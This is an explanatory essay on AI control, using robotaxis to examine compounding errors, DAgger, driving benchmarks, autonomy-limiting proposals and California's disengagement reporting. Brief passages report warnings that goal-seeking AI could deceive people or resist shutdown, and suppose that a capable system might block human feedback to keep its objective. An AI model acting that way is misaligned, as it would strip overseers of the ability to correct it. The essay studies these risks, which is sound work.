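With each stage, physicians would have less chance to correct an error in time. At first they could stop a wrong prescription before it reached the patient. Once they reviewed decisions only afterwards, the patient might already have used the cream. If they checked a weekly sample, they might notice a pattern of mistakes but would miss many individual ones.

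By the same arithmetic as before, 100 patients without a serious error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%, and 500 would show only that it is below about 0.6%. A serious error in 0.6% of cases would be intolerable for software that prescribed blood thinners, but acne creams are much less likely to do lasting harm. The short list of drugs would therefore make it reasonable to reduce supervision before anyone knew the error rate precisely. Robotaxi companies can't start with a task where errors do so little harm, although they can start at low speeds.

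Scope also has more than one dimension, as a comparison with Doctronic's software shows. The imagined acne software would choose from far fewer drugs but make a harder decision, because a patient who wants a renewal already has a doctor's diagnosis, while a new patient who asks for acne cream may not have acne.

### Can one task require broad competence?

Driving is a narrow task in an open-ended domain. Doing one task well in such a domain may require knowledge of many other things, which would undermine much of the argument that a narrow scope keeps a system under control.

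To avoid collisions, a car has to detect objects in its lane and notice those about to enter it, so it must track each object and predict where it will go. Its predictions have to remain good when the software labels an object as a bicycle one moment and a pedestrian the next, confuses two objects, or mistakes a reflection for a real car. The car also has to handle objects it can't recognise. Objects that its makers didn't list turn up quite often on public roads, and a car that could handle only the listed ones would fail whenever it met one of the others.

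A car might be safer than human drivers without handling every oddity, because people react slowly, get distracted and drive drunk. Cars will also hardly ever face the bizarre, invented dilemmas that seem to require a complete theory of ethics. Strange objects on the road are much more common, though, and sober drivers usually cope with them. A car that couldn't would need large advantages elsewhere to be as safe as a human driver. A good record on motorways wouldn't show that it was, because motorways have fewer surprises than city streets.

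Aguirre accepts that driving is only nominally a narrow task. He writes that a relatively small AI system can drive fairly reliably, but that the reliability such a safety-critical task demands requires extensive knowledge of the real world. Waymo's driverless service shows that engineers can build a car with enough of this knowledge to work without a driver. But if a car needs such broad knowledge, its makers can't list all the situations to test. It is also harder to claim that the car has no skills beyond its task, since software that predicts what pedestrians will do could have other uses.

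The argument about objectives is stronger. "Don't hit things" may be hard to achieve, but it is far easier to specify than everything that people value. A car could meet that objective by staying parked, and one that brakes hard for every plastic bag may get hit from behind, so developers also have to decide how to weigh progress against caution. But they can write most of this down, and a crash is a fairly clear sign that something went wrong, whereas there might be no such sign if a system's objective misrepresented what makes a human life go well.

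Drexler also distinguishes what a system knows from what it does, which suggests a reply to the point about skills. A good translation system may need to know about sport, chemistry and human motives, but it still only turns one text into another. He expects broad knowledge to be valuable, and not threatening in itself, in tasks from driving cars to designing a city's transport system.

Like the translation system, a self-driving car has only a few kinds of output. It can steer, accelerate, brake and signal, so it can't defraud or blackmail people, however much it has learned about them. But a bad translation usually does harm only if a reader acts on it, whereas a robotaxi acts on its own mistakes and can run someone over even with so few outputs.

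## Why might acting in a closed loop be what causes control problems?

When a self-driving car steers slightly too far to the right, its cameras show the road from a position where the car shouldn't be, and the software has to choose the next movement from that view. If it handles the new view a little worse than the old one, the car drifts further, and the next view is even less familiar. In an open loop, the first mistake wouldn't change the software's later inputs, so it couldn't compound in this way.

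This mechanism is the main technical reason to think AI becomes hard to control when it acts in a closed loop, even when its task is narrow. Engineers know it best from imitation learning, in which software learns to act by copying recorded examples from an expert. Researchers have built driving software this way since the late 1980s.

### How one error leads to others

Suppose driving software makes one decision at each of *T* steps. In the situations that an expert driver gets into, each decision has probability *ε* of differing from the expert's. Each step carries a penalty from 0, if all is well, to 1, if the car is off the road.

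If errors had no effect on later situations, the software would make *εT* errors on average. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that in a closed loop, this average can instead grow with the square of *T*.

Until its first error, the software has done exactly what the expert would have done, so the car is in a situation that the training examples cover. The probability that the first error comes at any particular step is therefore at most *ε*. After that error, the car may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. An error at the first step can spoil *T* steps, an error at the second can spoil *T* − 1, and so on. The total is at most

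*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

which is roughly half of *εT*². The half disappears if the errors come early. When *ε* is only an average over the drive, all the risk might fall on the first step, which would then go wrong with probability *εT* and spoil all *T* steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, therefore state the general result as

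cost of the learned software ≤ cost of the expert + *εT*²

The table works this out for software that makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of 0.001.

| Length of drive | Errors if each stood alone (*εT*) | Bad steps if the car never recovers | Upper bound (*εT*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps (10 seconds) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 steps (17 minutes) | 10 | 9,001 | 100,000 |

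The bound is uninformative once *T* reaches 1/*ε* (1,000 steps here), because a drive of 1,000 steps can't contain more than 1,000 bad ones. The figures for a car that never recovers assume a constant error rate until the first error, and they still rise about 75-fold when the drive is ten times longer. Ross and colleagues also quote an exact formula for a related problem, in which software predicts a sequence and each prediction feeds into the next. At the same error rate, it gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000.

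On an easy road, a drifting car often comes back by itself. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) therefore recommends thinking of *T* as how long one mistake can affect what follows, rather than as the number of decisions in the trip.

A supervising driver shortens the time the car spends off course. Suppose the driver corrects any error within 20 steps, or two seconds. Over 1,000 steps, the software would take the car off course about once, for at most 20 steps, whereas an unsupervised car that never recovered would spend 368 steps off course on average.

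### Learning to recover

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The software first learns from recordings of an expert driver. It then drives, preferably in a simulator, while the expert labels each situation the car reaches with the right action. The developers add these examples to the old ones, retrain the software on all of them, and repeat the process. The training data gradually comes to include the situations that the software's own mistakes produce and examples of how to recover from them.

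They tried this on Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track that floats in space. Software that learned only from a person's laps fell off about three or four times a lap, by Bagnell's account, and training it on more laps didn't help. The person's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so software that only copied the expert often got stuck against one.

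For DAgger, Ross and colleagues proved a bound of a different form:

cost of the learned software ≤ cost of the expert + *uεT* + a constant

Here *ε* is the error rate in situations that the software itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can always recover within five steps, *u* is about 5. An error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps then adds about 5 to the cost, apart from the constant, compared with up to 1,000 under the earlier bound.

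The improvement depends on the car being able to recover from mistakes. If one mistake can put it in a river, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the cost may again grow with the square of *T*. The software must also be flexible enough to fit the whole collection of examples, or *ε* will stay large. The proof assumes a learning method whose average performance over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions). Even then, it guarantees only that at least one version produced during training will do well, so developers have to test the versions to find it.

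DAgger also needs an expert to supply the correct actions. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that relying on manual labelling limits how far DAgger can scale. Some developers avoid manual labelling by using a program with access to the simulator's map as the expert.

Later theorists disagree about how fast errors must grow when software learns only from recordings. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that growth can be linear even without DAgger if training penalises the software more for giving the expert's action a lower probability. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the software uses one policy throughout, and that it could in principle copy the expert perfectly. When they trained software to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make it worse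 relative to the expert.

Steering may be harder to copy than pressing buttons, because a steering angle can take any value within a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that error can grow exponentially with the length of such a task, even in systems that seem well behaved. When the software picks from a fixed list of actions, error grows at most polynomially. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the results showing slower growth require a kind of accuracy that software can't feasibly achieve in continuous control. One of the paper's remedies is action chunking, in which the software carries out several planned actions before reacting to anything new. Briefly leaving the loop open may therefore make a system more reliable.

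### The same task with the loop open and closed

Driving benchmarks let researchers test the same software in both open and closed loop. nuPlan is a benchmark and simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. *NuPlan* (2021) describes an open-loop test in which software proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, but the path never moves the car. In the closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the proposed path, and the software plans again from wherever the car ends up.

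In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran several planners through both tests, using 1,118 scenarios. PDM-Open and Urban Driver are learned planners. The Intelligent Driver Model is a simple set of rules, more than 20 years old, for keeping a safe gap to the car ahead. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other traffic replays its recording | Closed loop, other traffic reacts |
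|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |

The tests measure different things, so we can't subtract 50 from 86 to get the effect of closing the loop. The open-loop score measures how close a plan comes to the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. The closed-loop score rewards progress and comfort, and heavily penalises collisions and leaving the road. The reversal in the ranking is more informative, but compounding error explains only part of it. In one scenario, the old rules put the car in a different lane from the human driver's, which lowered their open-loop score although the car stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in closed loop its small errors added up until the car left the road.

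*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. The first is that software in closed loop faces situations it has created rather than those of an expert, so its errors can compound. The other three are that open-loop tests penalise sensible alternatives to the expert's path, often leave out the reactions of other road users, and miss the effects of the controller that turns a plan into steering and braking.

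In a cleaner comparison, Dauner and colleagues built a planner in which a learned network adjusts a path produced by rules. The simulator's controller steers using only the first two seconds of that path. When the network could adjust only the part after those two seconds, the planner scored 84 in open loop and 92 in closed loop with reacting traffic. When the network could adjust the whole path, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58. Letting the network adjust the first two seconds made the plan a better forecast of human driving, but the car drove worse when it followed that plan.

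The simulator had its own flaws. It gave the planners the exact position of everything, and each scenario lasted only 15 seconds. The reacting cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may have given an unfair advantage to the planner that used the same rules.

Learned planners have improved a great deal since, and researchers now compare them mainly on NAVSIM, which scores single four-second plans made from moments in recorded drives. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, four models planned between 86% and 95% of turns successfully. In three realistic simulators where the models did the driving, the same four passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator. Recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%. The rule for passing a turn was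 more lenient in the simulators than on NAVSIM, but the scenes differed, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide.

They compared the plans of one model, garage, from two sets of starting points at similar junctions. When they placed the car where the human driver had been, the model's plans strayed from a narrow corridor around the human's path in 2% to 3% of frames. When garage had driven the car to the junction itself, its plans strayed in 12% of frames. This is the mechanism Ross and Bagnell described, in which a model's own earlier choices raise its error rate.

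Very small errors could decide whether a turn succeeded. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car by four degrees as it entered a junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, though only when the rotation was towards one side. In 71 turns that had failed, they also rotated each new plan to cancel the car's current heading error, typically by less than two degrees. With this correction, 36 of the turns passed, compared with only 3 when the rotations were the same size but in a random direction. Even a small outside correction could work if it came in time and in the right direction.

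Errors don't always grow. In one simulator, the four best models passed between 33% and 56% of turns but 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road. Cars drifted on straight roads too, but the models steered them back.

Gao and colleagues also retrained the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that wasn't designed to turn at junctions. In one simulator, the model passed 19% of turns at first, 51% after training on recorded drives, and 76% after DAgger. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, found a similar pattern across 433 scenes that weren't limited to turns. The car failed outright in 247 scenes at first, 91 after training on recordings, and 35 after closed-loop training. Most of the improvement came from recordings, but when the researchers left out the examples of the software correcting its own course, performance fell back close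 to the 91-failure level.

The same problem occurs in traffic. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that SimLingo, a widely used driving model, came much closer to collisions when it was driving than the examples in its training data did. Training in a closed loop may also make the remaining crashes milder. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a model trained partly by driving among copies of itself hit things at an average of 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the original model.

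Open-loop tests can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' published open-loop scores with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes. Among seven models, the distance between the predicted and the human path had little relation to the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of −0.36. Among eight models, NAVSIM's score, which penalises predicted collisions and leaving the road, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. Eight models are a small sample, and a test may rank models correctly without showing how often the best one will fail.

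Driving systems have also become much better at closed-loop driving in simulators. UniAD, an older model, scored about 46 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, and SimLingo scored 86 in 2025. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a system that coordinates a driving model while it runs, reached 97.71. But some closed-loop measures are flawed. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score, which is separate from its driving score, mostly measured how long a car stood still.

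Both kinds of test involved driving, so a narrow task didn't stop errors from growing. But the tests measure driving skill, which affects harm by changing the chance of error. Errors that grow on their own leave less time for correction, but tests in a simulator without a supervisor can't measure how often a person would correct them in time.

### Arguments for limiting autonomy

Several groups of researchers have based policy arguments on autonomy, mostly about systems more general than cars. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues described four properties that make a system more "agentic": its operators specify a goal without saying how to reach it, its actions affect the world without a person in between, its designers built it to pursue an objective, and its decisions depend on one another over a long period. They expected such systems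 to cause harms that are delayed or spread across society, and to leave people with less collective power. They also insisted that the people who build and run a system remain responsible for what it does.

A robotaxi affects the world directly, but it plans only seconds ahead and someone else chooses its destination. Driving tests Chan's second property better than the others. The third and fourth matter more for software agents that work on long projects.

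*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, links risk to autonomy. At the top of its scale of autonomy is a system that can write and run new code without limits set by its developers. The paper favours systems that keep some human control, and it cites a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems. If the computers had been able to launch missiles in response, nobody would have had time to check.

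Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also accept autonomous AI as long as people responsibly oversee it. They use a three-level scale from 1990, in which a system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the third develops its own objectives. They object mainly to the third level without oversight, which is a much stronger form of autonomy than a robotaxi's. But they think autonomous weapons without human oversight would threaten humanity's existence even at the second level. That argument depends on what a machine has the power to do, and doesn't require it to have its own goals.

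*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) warns that training very capable systems to pursue goals could lead them to deceive people or resist being switched off. It proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would form theories about the world and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals. Scientist AI could help researchers, or act as a safeguard that blocks another system's proposed action if it estimates that the action is too likely to cause harm.

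In a car, such a system might estimate the risk of a lane change without being able to steer. But once its estimates determine which actions go ahead, it is part of a closed loop, and a wrong estimate can cause harm, for instance by blocking a swerve that would have avoided a child. Removing the system's goals addresses the fear that it will deceive people, but its errors can still compound.

### Why is a thermostat easy to control?

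A thermostat runs a heating system in a closed loop for years without anyone approving its decisions. Adewumi and colleagues list it as a common example of the simplest kind of agent. Hardly anyone worries about controlling a thermostat, so neither a closed loop nor a lack of supervision can be enough to cause control problems.

Engineers usually close loops to correct errors. A driver who planned every movement in advance and then tried to park with their eyes shut would probably hit something, because they couldn't notice a slight slip of the wheel. With their eyes open, they would correct it without thinking. For some systems, engineers can prove that feedback will keep a machine on course despite any disturbance up to a certain size.

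A closed loop can be much safer than an open one or much more dangerous, depending on how the software responds to errors. Suppose a car slips sideways by up to one centimetre at every step, and the software's response multiplies the existing deviation by some factor before the next slip. If the factor is 0.9, the deviation never exceeds 10 centimetres. In an open loop there is no response, so the factor is 1 and the slips could add up to 50 centimetres after 50 steps. If the factor is 1.1, the deviation could exceed 11 metres after the same number of steps.

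A thermostat's designers can keep the factor below 1 because they understand nearly everything that matters about its surroundings. A car's surroundings are much harder to model, so its software may correct errors reliably on a straight road but amplify them at a junction. Developers may not discover which situations amplify errors until the car encounters them.

Speed also matters, because even an attentive person may not be able to correct a fast system before it does harm. A room takes many minutes to become uncomfortably hot, whereas a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second.

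The authority that people give a system also affects how much harm its errors can do. A household thermostat can waste fuel or leave a room cold, but a thermostat running the same simple loop in a vaccine store could ruin the whole stock. The second thermostat can do more harm because it controls something more valuable, although it has no extra tasks or autonomy.

Finally, although nobody has the job of supervising a thermostat, somebody in the room will notice the cold and correct it by turning the dial. Passengers in a robotaxi may notice that something is wrong but be unable to steer, and the company may not be watching at that moment.

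This explanation partly supports the case for narrow scope, because a thermostat's narrow task is one reason its designers can model its surroundings and limit its authority. But a robotaxi also has a narrow task, and both machines run without a supervisor, yet the robotaxi is much harder to keep under control. The difficulty of their surroundings, their speed and their power to do harm explain this difference better than the number of tasks or the degree of autonomy.

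A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees indefinitely, but it can't detect that the people in the room now want 18. No designer can foresee every change in what people want, so a system that runs for years also needs a second, slower loop in which people tell it what they now want. For example, a city might ask a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of a street where a school has opened. The cars' sensors could work perfectly without detecting that the city's wishes had changed.

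This second loop can fail too. A sufficiently capable system might have a reason to block people's feedback, because changing its objective could stop it from achieving the current one. People may also be unsure what they want, or unable to judge a system's actions well enough to give useful feedback. Driving software mostly avoids these problems because its purpose is fairly clear and it can't resist an update. For a robotaxi fleet, the second loop can also be slow without much harm. The company might take a week to close a street to its cars, whereas a car that starts to drift in a junction may need a correction within a second.

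## What did counting disengagements show?

Unlike simulator tests, many road tests of automated cars have a person in the driver's seat who might catch an error. From 2014, California required companies testing such cars on its public roads to report their disengagements, occasions when a car switched from automated to manual driving because of a failure or a danger. Journalists and campaigners compared the companies by miles driven per disengagement. The companies questioned the value of the data, though it was the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, according to Claims Journal (2020).

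Disengagement counts turned out to be much weaker evidence in the dispute over autonomy than they seem, and the state abandoned them in 2026. They seem useful because each disengagement appears to record an error that a person corrected in time.

### What companies had to report

Under the old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, switching off the automated driving counted as a disengagement if a failure of the technology had been detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car without a driver, switching it off counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required doing so.

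Each annual report covered December to November and gave the miles each car had driven in automated mode. For each disengagement, the company reported the type of road, the cause, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it.

California required disengagement reports only from companies with testing permits. They could leave out disengagements in simulations, on private roads, in other states or in any system below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They also didn't have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can sell its cars or charge for rides. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *AB3061*, would have required reports for deployed cars, but those cars were still exempt when the DMV released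 its figures in February 2026.

### The last annual figures

Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California between December 2024 and November 2025. The California State Assembly puts 4.192 million of them in driverless tests. The usual statistic is

miles per disengagement = miles driven in automated mode ÷ number of disengagements

Nuro, which supplies driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, drove 157,561 miles with 244 disengagements, or about 646 miles per disengagement. The table uses counts that the campaign group Consumer Watchdog took from the state's data for *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

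| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Together the three companies drove about 4.72 million miles. Subtracting the driverless miles from the 9 million leaves a similar number, so these figures probably cover only cars with a test driver.

Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements doesn't support Consumer Watchdog's claim that it "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements came at random and at a constant rate, about a third of the stretches between them would be longer than 700 miles. Small counts also make the averages unreliable. Under the same assumption, Zoox's 20 disengagements are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one in 39,000 miles to one in 99,000.

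Nuro's rate had been much better in 2024, at 2,044 miles per disengagement. A fall this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful, and the ratio would be the same in each case.

Waymo's results over several years are even harder to interpret. In early 2019 the company reported that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000, according to *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), a Robohub article by the self-driving-car consultant Brad Templeton. Crowe (2021) reported a figure of 29,945 for 2020 in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. At face value, the figures mean that Waymo's test cars needed a person about 56% more often in 2025 than in 2020. Yet by December 2025 its cars had driven 170.7 million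 miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Chowdhry (2026) in *Waymo*.

In 2020 a rival, Cruise, averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement, within 5% of Waymo's figure. It has since lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. Anyone relying on the measure in 2020 would have thought the two companies about equally ready, though one case isn't enough to show that it never predicts anything.

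### Why the ratio misleads

Companies train their test drivers to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers turn out to be unnecessary. Waymo finds out which ones mattered by replaying them in a simulator to see what the car would have done. Templeton lists the possible findings, each of which could count as one disengagement in the ratio. The driver may have worried about nothing, or another road user may have caused the trouble. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that would have hurt nobody, such as drifting out of its lane on an empty road. Or it may have been about to hit something, with results ranging from a scratch to a death.

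The software can also start a disengagement when one of its many self-checks fails. In finished software, other code would usually handle the problem and the car would keep driving. During testing, developers prefer to hand control to the driver and examine the fault later.

Even the rule's meaning was uncertain. Its text counted a takeover without a failure only if safe operation required it. But when the California DMV explained why it was dropping the rule, it described the rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company using the narrower reading could report far fewer disengagements than a company using the broader one, even if their cars drove identically.

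The companies reported their own figures, and the totals did not account for how hard the driving was. The Robot Report noted that a company testing on quiet roads would run into fewer problems than one testing in a busy city centre. Cruise often made this point about its own routes. The DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

A company could also improve its ratio by having its drivers intervene less. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles, and each company's software makes 100 dangerous errors. The first company's drivers are nervous, so they catch 99 errors but also take over 50 times unnecessarily. They disengage 149 times, or about once every 6,700 miles. The second company tells its drivers to give the software more time. They catch 80 errors and never take over unnecessarily, so they disengage once every 12,500 miles. The second company's ratio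 is nearly twice as good, although its drivers miss 20 errors and the first company's drivers miss one.

In terms of the earlier accounting of harm,

disengagements = exposure × chance of error × share of errors caught + unnecessary takeovers

Harm depends on the share of errors that nobody catches, which the disengagement reports didn't include. With the same software on the same roads, more watchful drivers would take over more often, which would make the test safer but lower the number of miles driven per disengagement.

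The disengagement figures also left out the best-developed service, Waymo's. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. The 3.35 million test miles behind its last ratio are a small part of its driving. They are also unrepresentative, because a company has most reason to keep a test driver in the car where it trusts its software least. Testing in a new city or with a new model of car could therefore make Waymo's ratio worse while its established service improved.

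### Reliance on the driver

Miles per disengagement roughly measures how much a company relies on a person to correct its cars during testing. If a company's figure rises from 1,000 to 20,000 on similar roads, with similar instructions to its drivers, its software has probably become less dependent on them. This comparison is useful to the company's engineers because they know whether the roads and instructions have changed.

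The number of miles per disengagement doesn't measure how hard the task is. All these cars had the same task, so differences in task scope can't explain why Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement and Nuro drove 646. Differences in their operating domains might explain the gap.

Disengagement counts don't measure harm either. By Templeton's rough figures, American drivers have a minor bump about every 100,000 miles, a crash they report to the police every 500,000, and a crash that injures someone every 1.5 million. If each of Waymo's 174 disengagements prevented a bump, then without them the cars would have had one every 19,234 miles, about five times as often as human drivers, leaving aside any errors the safety drivers missed. If only one disengagement in ten prevented a bump, the cars would have had one about every 192,000 miles, roughly half as often as human drivers. The public figures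 didn't include the share of disengagements that prevented a bump, and Templeton noted that Waymo hadn't published its rate of necessary interventions for a long time.

The reports also recorded who started each disengagement, which matters more for control than the ratio does. When a car hands over because a self-check has failed, it has detected its own problem, and a driverless version might be able to stop safely instead. But if a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is heading for a cyclist it hasn't detected, nothing in the car would have prompted a stop. The second kind is much better evidence of what would happen if the company removed the driver, but the usual ratio counts both kinds equally.

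### What replaced the count

When California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, it dropped disengagement reports because, in the DMV's words, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department wanted data on how the technology performed, unaffected by companies' operational decisions or cautious safety practices. The industry had opposed expanding the old reports and argued that other measures were more closely related to safety. The faults it described were real, though a regulator should be wary when the companies it regulates ask for a different measure.

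The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the new measures, and the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains which cars each measure covers.

| Report | What counts | Which cars | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System failures** | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and the person in the driver's seat takes over | Tests with a driver; Level 3 cars in public use | Autonomy: reliance on a person in the car |
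| **Immobilisations** | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and can't continue, so someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless tests; Level 4 and 5 cars in public use | Autonomy: whether the car can manage without a person |
| **Hard braking** | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | All tests | Chance of error |
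| **Miles travelled** | Miles driven, which for tests means miles in automated mode | All | Exposure |
| **Crashes** | Crashes that companies must report to the federal road-safety regulator | All | Harm |

Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless or automated test car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV. These notices help the DMV learn of errors that a company might miss or not consider serious.

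The new definition of a system failure excludes takeovers made only as a precaution. Companies must report every failure that led to a takeover, even if their simulations predict that the car would have stayed safe without the takeover.

But the definition requires a malfunction. If every part of a car works as designed and the software still misjudges a cyclist's path, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The rule also covers "degraded" performance, which could include such a mistake. If the DMV reads the rule narrowly, though, the count will leave out errors that only the driver noticed. The braking reports won't capture those errors either, since they cover only braking by the system.

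Immobilisation reports cover cars that have nobody to take over. For each immobilisation, the company must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether it was on railway tracks. It must also report whether several of its cars stopped within 50 metres of one another at the same time, which might reveal a fault shared across a fleet. The definition excludes stops where a remote assistant's advice is enough to get the car moving, although the reporting form lists a remote assistant's command as one way of clearing the lane. A fleet could therefore have few immobilisations and still depend heavily on remote assistants.

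The braking reports include what the system detected as the reason for braking, with "no recognized object" as one option. Frequent hard braking when nothing is there would point to a fault in perception. But the speed-limit threshold excludes many slower city streets, and a car that never brakes hard may be driving smoothly or failing to detect pedestrians. Companies also don't have to report hard braking that happens during public service.

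None of the five reports measures task scope. They do give some information about the operating domain, because companies must record where a test failure happened and whether weather, roadworks or the road surface contributed. A cluster of failures at roadworks, for example, would suggest excluding roadworks from the domain.

California limits the operating domain mainly through its permits. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires manufacturers of deployed cars to declare an operating domain and certify that the cars can't drive themselves in areas outside it. The DMV can also restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operating weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It later barred Waymo from the state's freeways after robotaxis drove through construction zones, according to CBS News'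 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Monthly reporting began only on 26 August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether the new measures are more useful than the old one.

### How many test miles would be enough?

Crashes are better evidence of harm than disengagements, but the worst crashes are so rare that a test fleet may drive for years without one. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far cars would have to drive to show they were safe.

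Their formula extends the earlier rule of about 3/*p* trials without a failure to any level of confidence, and treats each mile as a trial. To be confident to a level *C* that the failure rate per mile is below *F*, testers need this many miles without a failure:

miles needed = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *F*

Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher (−ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the human rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one person died, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

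All of California's test miles in the last reporting year add up to about a thirtieth of the 275 million. Less serious crashes are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. With Templeton's figure for injuries, the same formula gives about 4.5 million miles without an injury, which is still more than any of the three companies drove with a test driver that year.

The 2026 rules require makers of ordinary cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to offer a commercial service. If a car drove 50,000 miles without even a minor bump, its makers could be 95% confident only that it averages fewer than one bump every 17,000 miles or so. Templeton estimates that human drivers go about six times as far between bumps. The mileage requirement may expose a very bad system, but it can't show that a system is good. Manufacturers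 must also submit a safety case.

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant. A software update or a new city may change that rate, in which case some of the earlier miles no longer count as evidence. The formula also sets a low standard, since it tests only whether the cars are no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", in an abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

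They also expected the fleets of 2016 to take tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, so they called it impossible to prove safety this way before release. Waymo accumulated its 170.7 million driverless miles much faster than that, but it did so in the cities where it runs its commercial service. Before Waymo had driven those miles, California and other states had to decide whether to allow cars without drivers.

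## Can a person take back control in time?

A disengagement count records that somebody took over, but not whether they had any time to spare. A person can correct a driving system's error only if

time to notice + time to take over + time to manoeuvre < time until harm

The time to notice runs from the start of the problem until the car issues a takeover request or the driver sees the danger. The takeover time then runs until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time to manoeuvre is how long before impact the driver must start braking or steering to avoid it. The time until harm is how long the car would take to hit something if nobody acted.

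Suppose a car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour towards a broken-down lorry 200 metres ahead, which it would reach in 6 seconds. The system needs one second to detect the lorry and sound an alarm. Hard braking on a dry road stops the car in about 69 metres, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at full speed, so the driver has about 2.9 seconds after the alarm to start braking. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds stops about seven metres short of the lorry, while one who takes 4 seconds hits it at about 87 kilometres an hour.

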